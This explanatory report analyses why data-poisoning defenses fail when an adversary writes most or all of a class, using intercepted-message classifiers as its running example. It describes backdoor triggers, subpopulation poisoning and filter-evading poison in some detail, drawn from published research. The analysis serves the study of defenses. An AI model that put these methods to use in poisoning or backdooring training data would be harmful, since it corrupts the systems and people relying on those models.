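# Why poisoning defenses fail when an adversary writes most of a data class

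## Training data written by the party they describe

Data poisoning means shaping a model's training data so that the model errs in a way the adversary wants. In research on poisoning, the adversary is usually an outsider who slips a small number of bad samples into a large, mostly honest dataset. Most defenses therefore rely on the clean-majority assumption, which is that honest samples outnumber adversarial ones wherever a defense compares them. This is reasonable for photographs gathered from millions of websites, but much less so when a model has to learn what an organization is like from messages the organization wrote, because there may be no honest samples to outnumber the bad ones.

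### Classifiers, labels and classes

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into "spam" and "not spam". The filter learns its sorting rule from examples. A training algorithm receives each example with its correct answer, called a label, and adjusts the model to minimize a numerical measure of its error. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this supervised learning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. All the training samples with the same label form a class. After training, the model predicts labels for new inputs.

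A model learns whatever separates the classes in its training data. If every spam message mentions wristwatches and no other message does, a rule about wristwatches reduces the training error as well as any deeper rule would. Anyone who can influence what the examples have in common can therefore influence the rule the model learns.

### How intercepted messages become training data

Signals intelligence agencies intercept far more material than their staff can read. Canada's agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), intercepts, decrypts and analyzes foreign communications, increasingly with the help of artificial intelligence. CSE's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) describes a tool in development that translates from more than 200 languages, extracts relevant passages and groups the material by topic. The agency's researchers have also built and tested custom models for high-priority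 cases.

Recognizing an author is a separate task, and the US intelligence community has funded research on it. IARPA, its advanced research agency, began the HIATUS program in late 2022 to build tools that match texts by the same writer across different topics and genres. IARPA lists detecting counterintelligence risks among the uses.

The closest public case of a classifier trained on one organization's people comes from Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool uses positive unlabeled learning, in which an algorithm takes data on people the military already suspects of ties to a militant group and searches unlabeled data on a wider population for people who resemble them. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200 describes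 a similar system and mentions sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones as possible signs. Human Rights Watch believes the presented tool is either Lavender, which rates residents of Gaza by suspected membership in armed groups, or a related system. The military has acknowledged something like Lavender only as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". Unit 8200 also uses small language models to classify intercepted material, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

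The labels in the Gaza tool record suspicion, and Human Rights Watch objects that much of the process is guesswork. Suppose, more favorably to the agency collecting the data, that it knows for certain that some accounts belong to a particular organization. It copies the messages from those accounts and labels each with the organization's name. It does the same for several other organizations, trains a classifier on all the messages, and runs it on messages from accounts it cannot attribute to anyone. In this report, the agency is the collector, the party that gathers and labels the data and trains the model. The organization is the subject, the party that the data describe and that wrote them.

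### Who controls what

The organization being described chooses the messages' vocabulary, topics, and timing, and what they never mention. The collector labels each message by its source, so a message from the organization's account gets the organization's name, whatever it contains.

The labels are correct, and an auditor who checked every message in the class would confirm that the organization sent it. But the audit would not show whether the organization writes this way when it thinks nobody is reading, because the labels don't record whether a message is typical of its sender.

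Part of this situation is called "clean-label poisoning", a term NIST uses for attacks in which the adversary controls training examples but not their labels. NIST calls this restriction a "label limit". In its malware example, attackers can submit their own files to the platforms where security companies collect suspicious programs, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method determine the label. CSE's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes a similar case, in which a classifier quarantines files it predicts to be malicious. If commercial antivirus software later starts to flag the same file, the data scientists count the prediction as right and tune the model accordingly.

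Malware is a useful comparison because hostile authors wrote the entire class, but it differs from the intelligence classifier's data in two ways. Malware has many authors with no common plan, so one author's trick affects only a small part of the class, whereas each class in the intelligence classifier has a single author. An antivirus label also describes the file itself, which an outside party can examine, while the intelligence classifier's label depends only on where the message came from.

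Writers can change the features that such a model relies on, at least enough for the US government to fund work on both identifying authors and disguising them. IARPA's HIATUS program tests the two kinds of tools against each other, and scores the disguising tools on how well they defeat the identification tools. Disguising documents from an attribution system is different from corrupting the documents a system learns from, but a subject would need the same ability to change their own recognizable habits of writing.

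### Overall share and class share

Two fractions describe how much of a dataset an adversary wrote, and they can be very far apart. The overall share is the number of adversary-written samples divided by the size of the whole training set. The class share is the number of adversary-written samples in one class divided by the size of that class. (Samples that an adversary altered or relabeled count as adversary-written.)

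Start with the outsider. A dataset has N samples, and one class makes up a fraction q of them, so it holds qN samples, all honest. The adversary takes pN samples from other classes, alters them, and gives them this class's label. The class now holds qN + pN samples, of which pN are poison. N cancels, and

class share = p / (q + p).

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, uses this formula in a test of two poison detectors. One dataset, CIFAR-10, is a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so q is 0.10. An attack at an overall share of 10% moves 5,000 altered images into one class. The formula gives a class share of 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%, and Tamang counted exactly 10,000 images in the class after the attack, half of them poisoned. In the other dataset, of chest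 X-rays, the class under attack began with 1,214 images, about 26% of the data, and the attack added 471, so 28% of the class was poisoned. The overall share was 10% in both datasets, and the class share was nearly twice as high for the photographs only because the class under attack made up less of the data to begin with.

Setting the formula equal to one half gives p = q, so to make up half of a class, an adversary must match its number of honest samples. With ten equal classes that is 10% of the data, with a hundred it is 1%, and with a thousand it is 0.1%. Beyond one half, the honest samples are no longer a majority that a defense could rely on. In a dataset with many classes, an adversary can therefore write half of one with only a small share of the data.

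Under the formula, the class share stays below 100% as long as q is above zero. An outsider who relabeled all of the other nine classes in CIFAR-10 would reach only 90%, because the 5,000 original images would still be there. Adding more poison can't bring an outsider's share to 100%, because that would require a class with no honest samples. A subject has full authorship, meaning a class share of 100%, without adding anything, because it wrote every sample in its class.

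A single example can carry these distinctions. A collector has 60,000 intercepted messages from ten groups, 6,000 from each, and labels every message with the name of the group that sent it. Nine of the groups have no idea that anyone is reading. The tenth knows. If the tenth group counts as an adversary, its overall share is 10% and its class share is 100%. Outsiders with the same number of messages at their disposal would be in a much weaker position:

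| How 6,000 adversarial messages come to be among 60,000 | Overall share | Class share |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider replaces 600 messages in each of the ten classes | 10% | 10% in every class |
| An outsider alters 6,000 messages from nine classes and relabels them into the tenth | 10% | 50% in the tenth class (6,000 of 12,000) |
| The tenth group writes its own class | 10% | 100% in the tenth class |

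A collector who assumed that at most a tenth of the data was bad would be right in every row.

### What a subject might want, and how much it might control

The group's most obvious aim is to avoid being recognized later. It writes one way while the collector is gathering training data and another way when it has something to hide, so the classifier has learned only the first. People already try something similar with photographs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes tools that let social media users alter pictures of themselves before posting them, so that a face recognition system trained on the pictures fails to match the real face. However, one of these tools, Fawkes, later turned out not to work against real-world systems.

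A subject may instead want others to be mistaken for it. Goldblum and colleagues describe a similar attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker filled spam messages with words common in legitimate email. The training set correctly labeled those messages as spam, so the filter learned to give legitimate email higher spam scores. The tenth group could do the same to the ninth by borrowing its slang and preoccupations. The collector's analysts would then investigate the wrong people, or receive so many false alarms that they stopped trusting the classifier.

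The third aim is to plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen output when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. CSE lists such attacks among the threats it anticipates. NIST notes that, in the literature, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the later inputs. This requirement is a real obstacle for most outsiders but hardly one for a subject, which writes the training messages and keeps writing afterwards. The correct labels do limit what a subject can plant. Papers on backdoors focus on the class whose label the poisoned samples carry, here called the attacked class, and for a subject that class is always its own. By putting an odd phrase into all 6,000 messages, the tenth group can teach the model that the phrase means "tenth group". It cannot directly teach the model that the phrase means "ninth group", because none of its messages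 carry that label. It can, however, drop the phrase when it wants to avoid being identified, or get other people to use it.

How much of this is feasible depends on how much of the class the subject controls, and the members of a group may not all act together. Perhaps only the leadership knows about the interception and adjusts what it writes, while the other members write as before. If the leadership wrote 1,500 of the 6,000 messages, the adversary controls 25% of the class and 2.5% of all the data. If members who wrote 4,500 of the messages know, it controls 75% of the class and 7.5% of the data. If everyone knows, it controls the whole class. Across these cases, the adversary's share of all the data rises only from 2.5% to 10%, while the honest share of the class falls from 75% to zero.

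### Authorship is not deception

A subject can control training data without meaning to deceive anyone. NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. An outsider has to work to get that control, and the effort is a sign of intent. A subject has it without trying, since people ordinarily write their own messages. A source who spoke to +972 Magazine about the large language model that Unit 8200 was training on intercepted Palestinian conversations gave the example of a phone call in which one person tells another to come outside because they are waiting by the school. The call has no intelligence value, but the source described such talk as "gold" for training, and the two speakers produced every word of the call without a model in mind.

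Even a group that knows or suspects its messages are being intercepted may keep writing as usual, because its members still need to communicate and disguising their messages is inconvenient. The share of a class that the group writes is therefore an upper limit on how much of the class is poisoned, and the actual amount may be lower.

In the example of the ten groups, each group wrote all of its own class, so authorship alone does not distinguish the tenth class from the others. The tenth group differs because it knows about the collector and may have acted on that knowledge. The collector might not be able to tell either of these things from 6,000 correctly labeled messages. To find out, the collector would want a trusted sample, which is a sample of the group's real behavior that arrived by a route the group did not control.

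## Why recovery from bad data needs an honest majority

Long before anyone poisoned a neural network, statisticians dealing with recording errors worked out how many bad values a dataset can contain before a calculation's answer becomes worthless. For a large family of sensible calculations, the limit is half of the data. This limit comes from the data rather than from any particular calculation, so a better algorithm does not remove it.

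### The breakdown point

Suppose the collector wants to estimate the typical length of a group's messages, but some of the recorded lengths are false. The mean is a poor choice because a single extreme value can move it anywhere. The median, which is the middle value when the lengths are sorted, is much more reliable. As long as most values are honest, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values, whatever the false ones are. If most values are false, they can move the median anywhere too.

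Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis introduced a measure of this difference called the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary has to alter to push a method's answer arbitrarily far away. It is 1/n for the mean of n values and one half for the median. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls wanting a simple indication of how far reality could depart from an idealized model before his approximations stopped being useful.

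Davies and Gather (2005) prove in *Breakdown and groups* that no method can improve on the median's limit of one half if it has one natural property: adding the same amount to every value raises the answer by that amount. A small example based on theirs shows why. Suppose the honest values are 1.3, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.8, and an adversary controls three of them. Adding 100 to one copy of each number gives 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 101.3, 101.5 and 101.8. Subtracting 100 instead gives −98.7, −98.5, −98.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8. Every value in the first altered dataset is 100 higher than its counterpart in the second, so the method's answers for the two must also differ by 100. At least one of those answers is therefore 50 or more away from the answer for the honest data. The adversary can make this error as large as they like by using a larger number than 100, so no method with this property can tolerate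 the corruption of half the data.

Without that property, the limit disappears. A method that always answers 1.5 never breaks down, but it is useless. Davies and Gather mention a more useful exception: someone who already knows the range of possible answers can build it into the method and reach a breakdown point of 100%. If the collector knows that nobody in the group writes more than 500 words at a time, no amount of false data will produce an estimate of a million words. But a breakdown point of 100% is a much weaker guarantee than it seems, because an adversary with a majority can still put the estimate anywhere below 500.

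Davies and Gather point out that an analyst may be able to find a few points lying close to a straight line even when 99% of the data are noise. This works because noise doesn't form lines, but an adversary who knew what the analyst was looking for could place points along a second line.

In practice, methods often break when well under half the data is bad. A classifier may describe a message by hundreds or thousands of numbers. Hampel recalls that a breakdown point of one half seemed easy to reach until Maronna showed in 1976 that, for such high-dimensional data, a natural family of estimators can break at about one over the number of dimensions. Taking the median of each number separately avoids this, but Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, show that an adversary can then bias every median a little, and the small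 errors add up. When contamination is the main source of error, the worst-case squared error exceeds the best achievable one by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions.

### Two truths behind the same data

An adversary below the breakdown point can still mislead the collector, only not without limit. The standard way to measure how much comes from the statistician Peter Huber. In his model, a fraction 1 − e of the samples follow the true distribution P, and the remaining fraction e follow a distribution Q that the adversary chooses freely. The collector sees only the mixture:

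observed data = (1 − e)P + eQ.

Within a single class, e is the class share.

Suppose the collector wants to know how much of a group's ordinary traffic concerns money. It has 6,000 of the group's messages, of which 2,000 concern money, and it knows that 1,000 of the 6,000 are false, but not which ones, so e is one sixth. The true share could be 20%, in which case 1,000 of the 5,000 honest messages are about money and so are all 1,000 false ones. It could also be 40%, in which case 2,000 of the honest messages are about money and none of the false ones are. Both cases produce the same counts, so the collector can't tell from them which share is correct.

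The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the example it is 0.2, the gap between 20% and 40%. Chen and colleagues state that when a fraction e of the data is arbitrary, nobody can tell two possible true distributions P1 and P2 apart if their total variation distance is at most e/(1 − e). For e = 1/6, this limit is exactly 0.2.

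The general construction works like the example. Let t be the distance between P1 and P2, and imagine drawing the two distributions on top of each other. They overlap in an area of size 1 − t. P1 also has a surplus of size t, in the places where it is higher than P2, and P2 has a surplus of the same size where it is higher than P1. If the truth is P1, the adversary adds the surplus of P2. If the truth is P2, the adversary adds the surplus of P1. In both cases the result is the overlap plus both surpluses, with a total size of 1 + t. The adversary supplied t of this, so

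e = t / (1 + t), which rearranges to t = e / (1 − e).

If the two truths are closer together than this, the adversary has messages left over, and it makes those the same in both cases.

More data does not help, because the two truths produce the same distribution, not just similar samples. Chen and colleagues show that any method's worst-case error is at least the larger of the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and an error due to contamination, which doesn't. When the task is to estimate the average of bell-shaped data with p dimensions from n samples, the squares of these errors are of the order of p/n and e², where e is the contaminated fraction. At 1% contamination, extra data stops helping at very roughly 10,000 samples per dimension.

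The limit e/(1 − e) rises from 0.11 when the adversary writes 10% of a class to 0.33 at 25% and 1 at 50%. Two distributions can be at most 1 apart, so an adversary who writes half of a class can make any two possible true distributions look alike. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a simple example in which half of the data are real and the other half follow the same distribution with its average moved far away. The data then form two clusters of the same size and shape, and either could be the real one. The paper's methods therefore return a short list of candidate answers instead of one, or use a few verified samples to choose from the list.

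Even when most of the data are false, they limit what the honest data can contain. In the earlier case, 4,500 of the tenth group's 6,000 messages come from members who know about the interception, and 1,500 honest messages come from members who do not. If 600 of the 6,000 messages concern money, at most 600 of the 1,500 honest messages do, or 40%. In general, if the adversary writes a share e of the class, nothing can be more than 1/(1 − e) times as common in the honest data as in the observed data. That multiplier is 4 when e is 75% and 20 when e is 95%.

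When the group writes all of the data (e = 1), this last constraint disappears. The mixture formula becomes "observed data = Q", which no longer contains P, so every possible truth is compatible with every possible dataset. A collector that receives 6,000 messages about football learns that the group can send such messages, but it may know nothing about what the group discusses elsewhere.

This limits what the collector can guarantee, but a classifier trained on the group's messages may still work well if the group was writing as usual.

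### What an overall guarantee leaves out

Kearns and Li (1993) proved the corresponding limit for classifiers. In their model of malicious errors, an adversary supplies each training example with probability b, choosing both its content and its label. They showed that, for almost any learning task, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most r unless b is smaller than r/(1 + r), which is the same formula as before with different letters.

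Suppose a training set has 101 examples, 100 of them honest, and one of the honest examples is about boats. Two candidate rules agree on everything except boats, which one rule assigns to the ninth group and the other to the tenth. The honest boat example is labeled "tenth group", and the adversary's single example, also about boats, is labeled "ninth group". The learner has one example supporting each rule and no way to choose between them. If it chooses wrongly, it will misclassify every future message about boats, or 1% of honest traffic. The adversary needed 1/101 of the data, which is the bound r/(1 + r) for r = 1%.

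In this example the guarantee fails only slightly, since the classifier is still right 99% of the time, but all of its errors are on boats. An overall error rate averages over all the data, so it doesn't limit the error rate within any small part. If a hundred groups send equal amounts of traffic, a classifier can misclassify every message from one of them and still be 99% accurate.

For the collector with ten groups, the overall bound is even less useful. The tenth group's overall share is 10%, and the lowest error rate that anyone could guarantee against that share of malicious errors is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. Because the group sends only 10% of the traffic, a classifier that never recognized it could still meet the guarantee.

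### Outvoting a subpopulation

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that exploits this gap between the whole and its parts. A subpopulation here is a set of inputs that resemble each other, such as photographs of older men with beards. The attacker tries to sharply reduce the model's accuracy on one subpopulation without affecting its accuracy on the rest. In one experiment with a training set of 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, fewer than 150 poisoned images cut the model's accuracy on one cluster of images by 74 percentage points. For the five worst-hit clusters in this setup, accuracy on images outside the targeted cluster fell by only about 1.3 points on average.

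Jagielski and colleagues' Theorem 7.1 gives conditions under which such an attack must succeed. The data consist of k non-overlapping subpopulations, with two possible labels. The learner must be "locally dependent", which means that the label it assigns to a subpopulation depends only on the labels of the training samples inside that subpopulation. For example, a locally dependent learner that minimizes its training errors takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. For any dataset of n samples, at most n/k poisoned samples are enough to give the learner no better than an even chance of returning the classifier it would have learned from clean data.

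The proof constructs an attack on the subpopulation with the fewest samples, which has at most n/k of them because k subpopulations share n samples. The attacker adds a copy of each of these samples with the opposite label. The labels are now tied, and nothing in the data distinguishes the original samples from the copies. One more poisoned sample would break the tie in the attacker's favor. If one subpopulation is much rarer than the others, the attack needs even fewer samples. When the rarest makes up a fraction a of the population, fewer than 2an poisoned samples will almost certainly be enough. In a dataset of 1,000 samples with five subpopulations, the rarest of which makes up 1%, this means about 20 poisoned samples, whereas the n/k bound allows for 200.

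Jagielski and colleagues rely on Vitaly Feldman's earlier work, which showed that nearest-neighbor methods, mixture models and some very large linear models are locally dependent, and offered evidence that neural networks are too. Their own experiments suggest that neural networks are only partly locally dependent. Some subpopulations were hard to attack, and accuracy did not fall to zero on any subpopulation, even when its poisoned samples outnumbered its clean ones by two to one. They also note that the theorem covers only defenses without human input. A varied and carefully annotated test set could reveal an attack in progress, if the defender knew which subpopulations to include.

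The attack relies on false labels, which a subject can't produce, and it requires an outsider to match the honest samples in a subpopulation one for one. A subject can instead mislead the classifier by avoiding a topic while the collector gathers data. Suppose the tenth group never mentions shipments during that time. Every training message about shipments then comes from the other nine groups, and a locally dependent learner will assign the topic to one of them. When the tenth group later writes about shipments, the classifier names the wrong group.

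Larger models seem to come closer to the theorem's assumption. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on demographic records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities, with several model sizes for each. They extended the theorem from the smallest subpopulation to any subpopulation. They expected that bigger models, which memorize more, would treat each subgroup more separately and be damaged more by poison inside it. With two poisoned samples for every clean one in the attacked subgroup, average damage was 89% greater in the largest models than in the smallest for the records, 45% greater for the comments and 22% greater for the photographs. On one subgroup of 314 comments, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. All these models are tiny by today's standards, so applying the result to current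 models means extrapolating.

Gupta and colleagues also found that very small subgroups were hard to poison. The average loss in the smallest was only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. They conclude that the models did not generalize the poisoned behavior across such a small group. In a separate experiment with artificial data, they found that simple models resisted poison because nearby subgroups with correct labels kept the decision boundary in place.

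A small class is unlikely to have the same protection. In these experiments, the honest labels also appeared outside the subgroup under attack, so the model could learn from other subgroups what a harmless comment looks like, for example. But the label "tenth group" appears only in the tenth group's own class. If the group wrote every message in that class with the collector in mind, the training set contains no honest samples with that label.

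### Triggers and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes an argument about backdoors similar to the two-truths argument about frequencies and averages. Most defenses treat samples that contain a trigger as outliers, but a trigger is just a feature that predicts a label, and natural data contain many such features.

Two examples from Khaddaj and colleagues use ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the labels. A model trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. Yet the labels were correct, and a cat in a hat is unusual but possible. In the second example, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small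 tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", which is a backdoor by most definitions even though nobody planted it.

A defender who looks only at the data can't separate these cases. The same photographs could come from an attacker with image-editing software or from cat owners with a sense of humor. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense has to assume something about the natural data or about the attack, and they sort existing defenses by what they assume. Each assumption has a known way of failing, and a class with a single author puts further strain on all of them:

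| What the defense assumes | How it can fail, according to Khaddaj and colleagues | What happens if the subject wrote the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples look different in the model's representations | An attacker who knows the defense makes them look alike | The class may contain no clean samples to compare with |
| The trigger is small or has a certain form | A hat is neither tiny nor suspicious | Any phrase or habit of writing can be the trigger |
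| Poisoned samples do not help the model with clean ones | Poison with correct labels can help | Every message helps the model recognize others from the same period |
| Common natural features are enough for good accuracy, and more samples contain them than the attacker can alter | Many useful features are rare | The subject can alter every sample that has them |

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. This assumption is appealing because a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the trigger has a large effect on the model. If a natural feature had an even larger effect, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first.

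To make "strongest" precise, Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any property that an input either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average output on inputs with the feature after training on exactly k samples that have it, where a higher output means that the model favors the given label more strongly. The strength of the feature at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more such sample. They then assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of training samples. To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each attack they studied, and compared models that had seen more triggered images with models that had seen fewer.

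The defense worked well. In one test, a backdoored model classified only 20% of images correctly when they contained the trigger. After the defense removed the 10% of training images it found most suspicious, a newly trained model got 85% right. The assumption held from the start in seven of the eight attacks. In the eighth, 5% of the training images contained the trigger, and its measured strength was close to zero because each model, trained on half of the data, had already seen so many triggered images that one more made no difference. The estimated strengths scored 61 at separating poisoned from clean images, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When Khaddaj and colleagues used random subsets of 30% instead of half, the score rose to 99.

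Suppose the tenth group puts the odd phrase into all 6,000 of its messages and no other group uses it. A random half of the collector's data would contain about 3,000 messages with the phrase, probably far more than a model needs to learn it, so its measured strength would again be close to zero. Smaller subsets might solve that problem, but they would not distinguish the phrase from the group's genuine dialect if the dialect also appears in all 6,000 messages and no others. By definition, a feature's strength depends only on which training samples have it, so the two would have exactly the same strength, without the margin that the assumption requires.

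So at best, the method could flag every message that has both features, which is the whole class. In most of their tests, Khaddaj and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of the training data, and the tenth group's messages are exactly 10% of the collector's. If the method worked perfectly, it would delete all of them. The new classifier could then not identify the tenth group at all, which is what a group trying to avoid recognition would want.

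The method is more likely to work when the subject controls only part of the class. If the leadership put the phrase into its own 1,500 messages and the other members never used it, the phrase and the dialect would appear in different sets of messages, and the collector could measure them separately. As more members use the phrase, the two sets overlap more, and they can be identical when the subject writes the whole class.

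A group that only wants to avoid recognition might not plant a phrase. It could instead leave out the topics and habits that would later identify it, and a search for strong features would miss this because it covers only what the messages contain.

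## Filters that remove unusual samples

A common defense against poisoning is to delete the training samples that look least like the others and train on the rest. This works well for accidental errors, since a mistyped number or a garbled message usually stands out. Against an adversary, its success depends on what the filter treats as normal, and most filters compute that from the same data they are supposed to clean.

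### What "normal" is computed from

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes these filters as variations on one procedure. The defender computes a description of normal data from the whole training set, including any poison, and scores each sample by how far it departs from that description. The defender then discards the highest-scoring samples, typically a fixed fraction of each class, and trains the model on the rest.

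A distance filter removes the messages farthest from the center of their class. To find the center, it converts each message into a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears, and averages the lists for that class. A variant called the slab filter measures distance only along the line between the centers of two classes, because differences in other directions may be irrelevant to telling the classes apart.

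A neighbor filter removes samples that have few similar samples nearby. Koh and colleagues score each sample by its distance to the fifth-nearest sample. A group that writes both shipping orders and birthday greetings can therefore keep both kinds of message, even if neither is close to the group's average. But a handful of nearly identical bad samples will also pass, because they are close to each other.

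A loss filter trains a model on all the data, then removes the samples that the model fits worst. These are the samples with the highest loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. A sample therefore counts as normal if it matches what the model has learned, including anything the model learned from poison.

### Where the center of a class lies

Some simple arithmetic shows how a distance filter goes wrong. Suppose a single number describes each message, that every honest message in a class is at 0 and that every adversarial one is at D. If the class share is e, the average of all the messages is

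e × D + (1 − e) × 0 = eD.

The honest messages are therefore eD away from the center, and the adversarial ones are (1 − e)D away. The adversarial messages are farther out as long as e is below one half. Above one half, the honest messages are farther out. Here is what happens in a class of 100 messages if the filter removes the 20 farthest from the center:

| Adversarial messages | Center | Distance of honest messages | Distance of adversarial messages | What the filter removes |
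|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2D | 0.2D | 0.8D | All 20 adversarial messages |
| 60 | 0.6D | 0.6D | 0.4D | 20 of the 40 honest messages |
| 100 | D | No honest messages | About 0 | The 20 least typical adversarial messages |

If 20 of the 100 messages are adversarial, the filter removes all of them and no honest ones, but if 60 are adversarial, it removes 20 honest messages and raises the adversary's share of the class from 60% to 75% (60 of the remaining 80). Running the filter again would remove the last 20 honest messages. Replacing the average with the median wouldn't help, because the median also breaks down once half the messages are adversarial.

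With 100 adversarial messages, the center is the subject's own average, and the filter removes the messages farthest from it. Suppose the tenth group has agreed to write in an artificial style while the collector is listening, but its members sometimes forget. A filter that removes 5% of the class deletes 300 of the 6,000 messages. These are likely to include the ones in which somebody forgot, which the collector would most want to keep.

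### Trusted centers

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) measured how much a filter's effectiveness depends on where its center comes from. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell 1s from 7s, using 13,007 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The adversary could add 30% as many poisoned images as there were clean ones. The defender combined a distance filter with a slab filter.

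Steinhardt and colleagues calculated that if the filters used the true class centers, unaffected by poison, no attack of this size could raise the error rate on new images above 7%. The attacks they tried reached at most 4%. The bound is approximate because it assumes that new images resemble the clean training images and that the filters don't remove too many important clean ones. When the defender computed the centers from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error rate from 1% to 40%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. In a similar test on photographs of dogs and fish, the bound with true centers was 10%, and an attack on computed centers reached 22%.

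The successful attack on the digits put almost all of its poison in one place, which moved the average of one class. This also turned the line between the two centers, along which the slab filter measures distance, so samples far outside the original limits could pass. The adversary did not need a majority of the class to do this. The two digits are about equally common, so if nearly all the poison carried one label, it made up roughly 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3), or 37.5%, of that class. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the filters worked with computed centers.

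A trusted center gives the filter a reference point that the adversary cannot move. In the arithmetic above, if the filter measured distance from 0, the honest messages would be at distance 0 and the adversarial ones at distance D, whatever the adversary's share of the class. If the adversary wrote the whole class, a filter with a fixed distance limit below D would reject every message. The collector would then know not to rely on the messages, but would have nothing left to train on. A filter that removed the farthest 5% would keep the other 95%, because its cutoff would still depend on the data.

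For the tenth group, the true center is the average of how the group writes when it is not changing its writing for the collector. Only trusted samples could provide that average.

Filters may fail on text even when they know the true centers. Steinhardt and colleagues also attacked a classifier that sorts IMDB reviews into positive and negative. With such filters in place, adding 3% poison raised the classifier's error rate from 12% to 23%. The data included 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive. This gave the adversary many ways to construct harmful reviews that stayed within the filters' limits. Intercepted messages are probably more like these reviews than like handwritten digits.

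### Poison that looks normal

In the distance filter calculation, all the poison was in one place, far from the honest data. An adversary who knows about filters will make the poison less conspicuous. Koh and colleagues tested five filters: the distance, slab, neighbor and loss filters, and one that removes samples outside the data's main directions of variation. The filters defeated every existing attack the researchers tried, but none of those attacks had been designed to evade the filters.

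Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that took the filters into account. They placed poisoned samples close together, which makes each one look normal to a neighbor filter and makes the model more likely to fit them. They also searched for the most damaging samples that the other filters would accept. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier for IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%. Each of the five filters removed 5% of every class, which was more samples in total than the adversary had added.

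These failures began when poison made up far less than half of a class. About 30% of the Enron emails were spam, so even if all the poison had been labeled spam, it would have made up only 0.03/(0.30 + 0.03), or 9%, of that class.

The attackers in these experiments had some advantages that a subject would lack. They chose the labels of their poisoned samples, and they knew the clean training data, the training method and the test data. Even without the test data, the two strongest attacks raised the error rate on the Enron emails to 16.5% and 19%. The loss filter did much better when the defender trained the model in a way the attacker had not expected. But unlike these attackers, a subject that writes its whole class doesn't have to hide its samples among anyone else's.

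Loss filters have a problem similar to the moving center. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a category. One of the filters they tested, TRIM, repeatedly selects the samples that the current model fits best and retrains the model on them. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned samples when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned samples. They believe the poison had shifted the model so far toward the poisoned samples that it fit the honest ones about as badly, or worse.

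Beyond a certain share of poison, called the breaking point, a filter can do more harm than good. On real data about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use, most of the filters produced a worse model than no filter when the attacker prioritized staying hidden over causing damage. A new filter that accounts for the model's uncertainty did better than most of the others once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data. A method that uses a small trusted dataset also did well, except on house prices.

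If the tenth group writes all of its messages in the same artificial style, a loss filter will catch few of them. The labels are correct and the style is consistent, so the model should fit the messages easily. The highest losses will come from messages that depart from the style or resemble another group's writing.

### Comparing labels with those of neighbors

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes a neighbor filter that also uses labels. It is designed to stop attacks that make a model misclassify one particular image, such as a photo of an airplane. The adversary makes small changes to several pictures of frogs so that the network's representations of them lie close to its representation of the airplane. The pictures still look like frogs to people and are correctly labeled "frog", but a model trained on them learns to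 classify the airplane as a frog.

For each training sample, Deep k-NN finds the k samples with the most similar representations and takes the most common label among them. If the sample has a different label, the filter removes it. The altered frog images have airplane images as neighbors, so the most common label is "airplane" and the filter removes the frogs. Against one attack, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Against another, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones.

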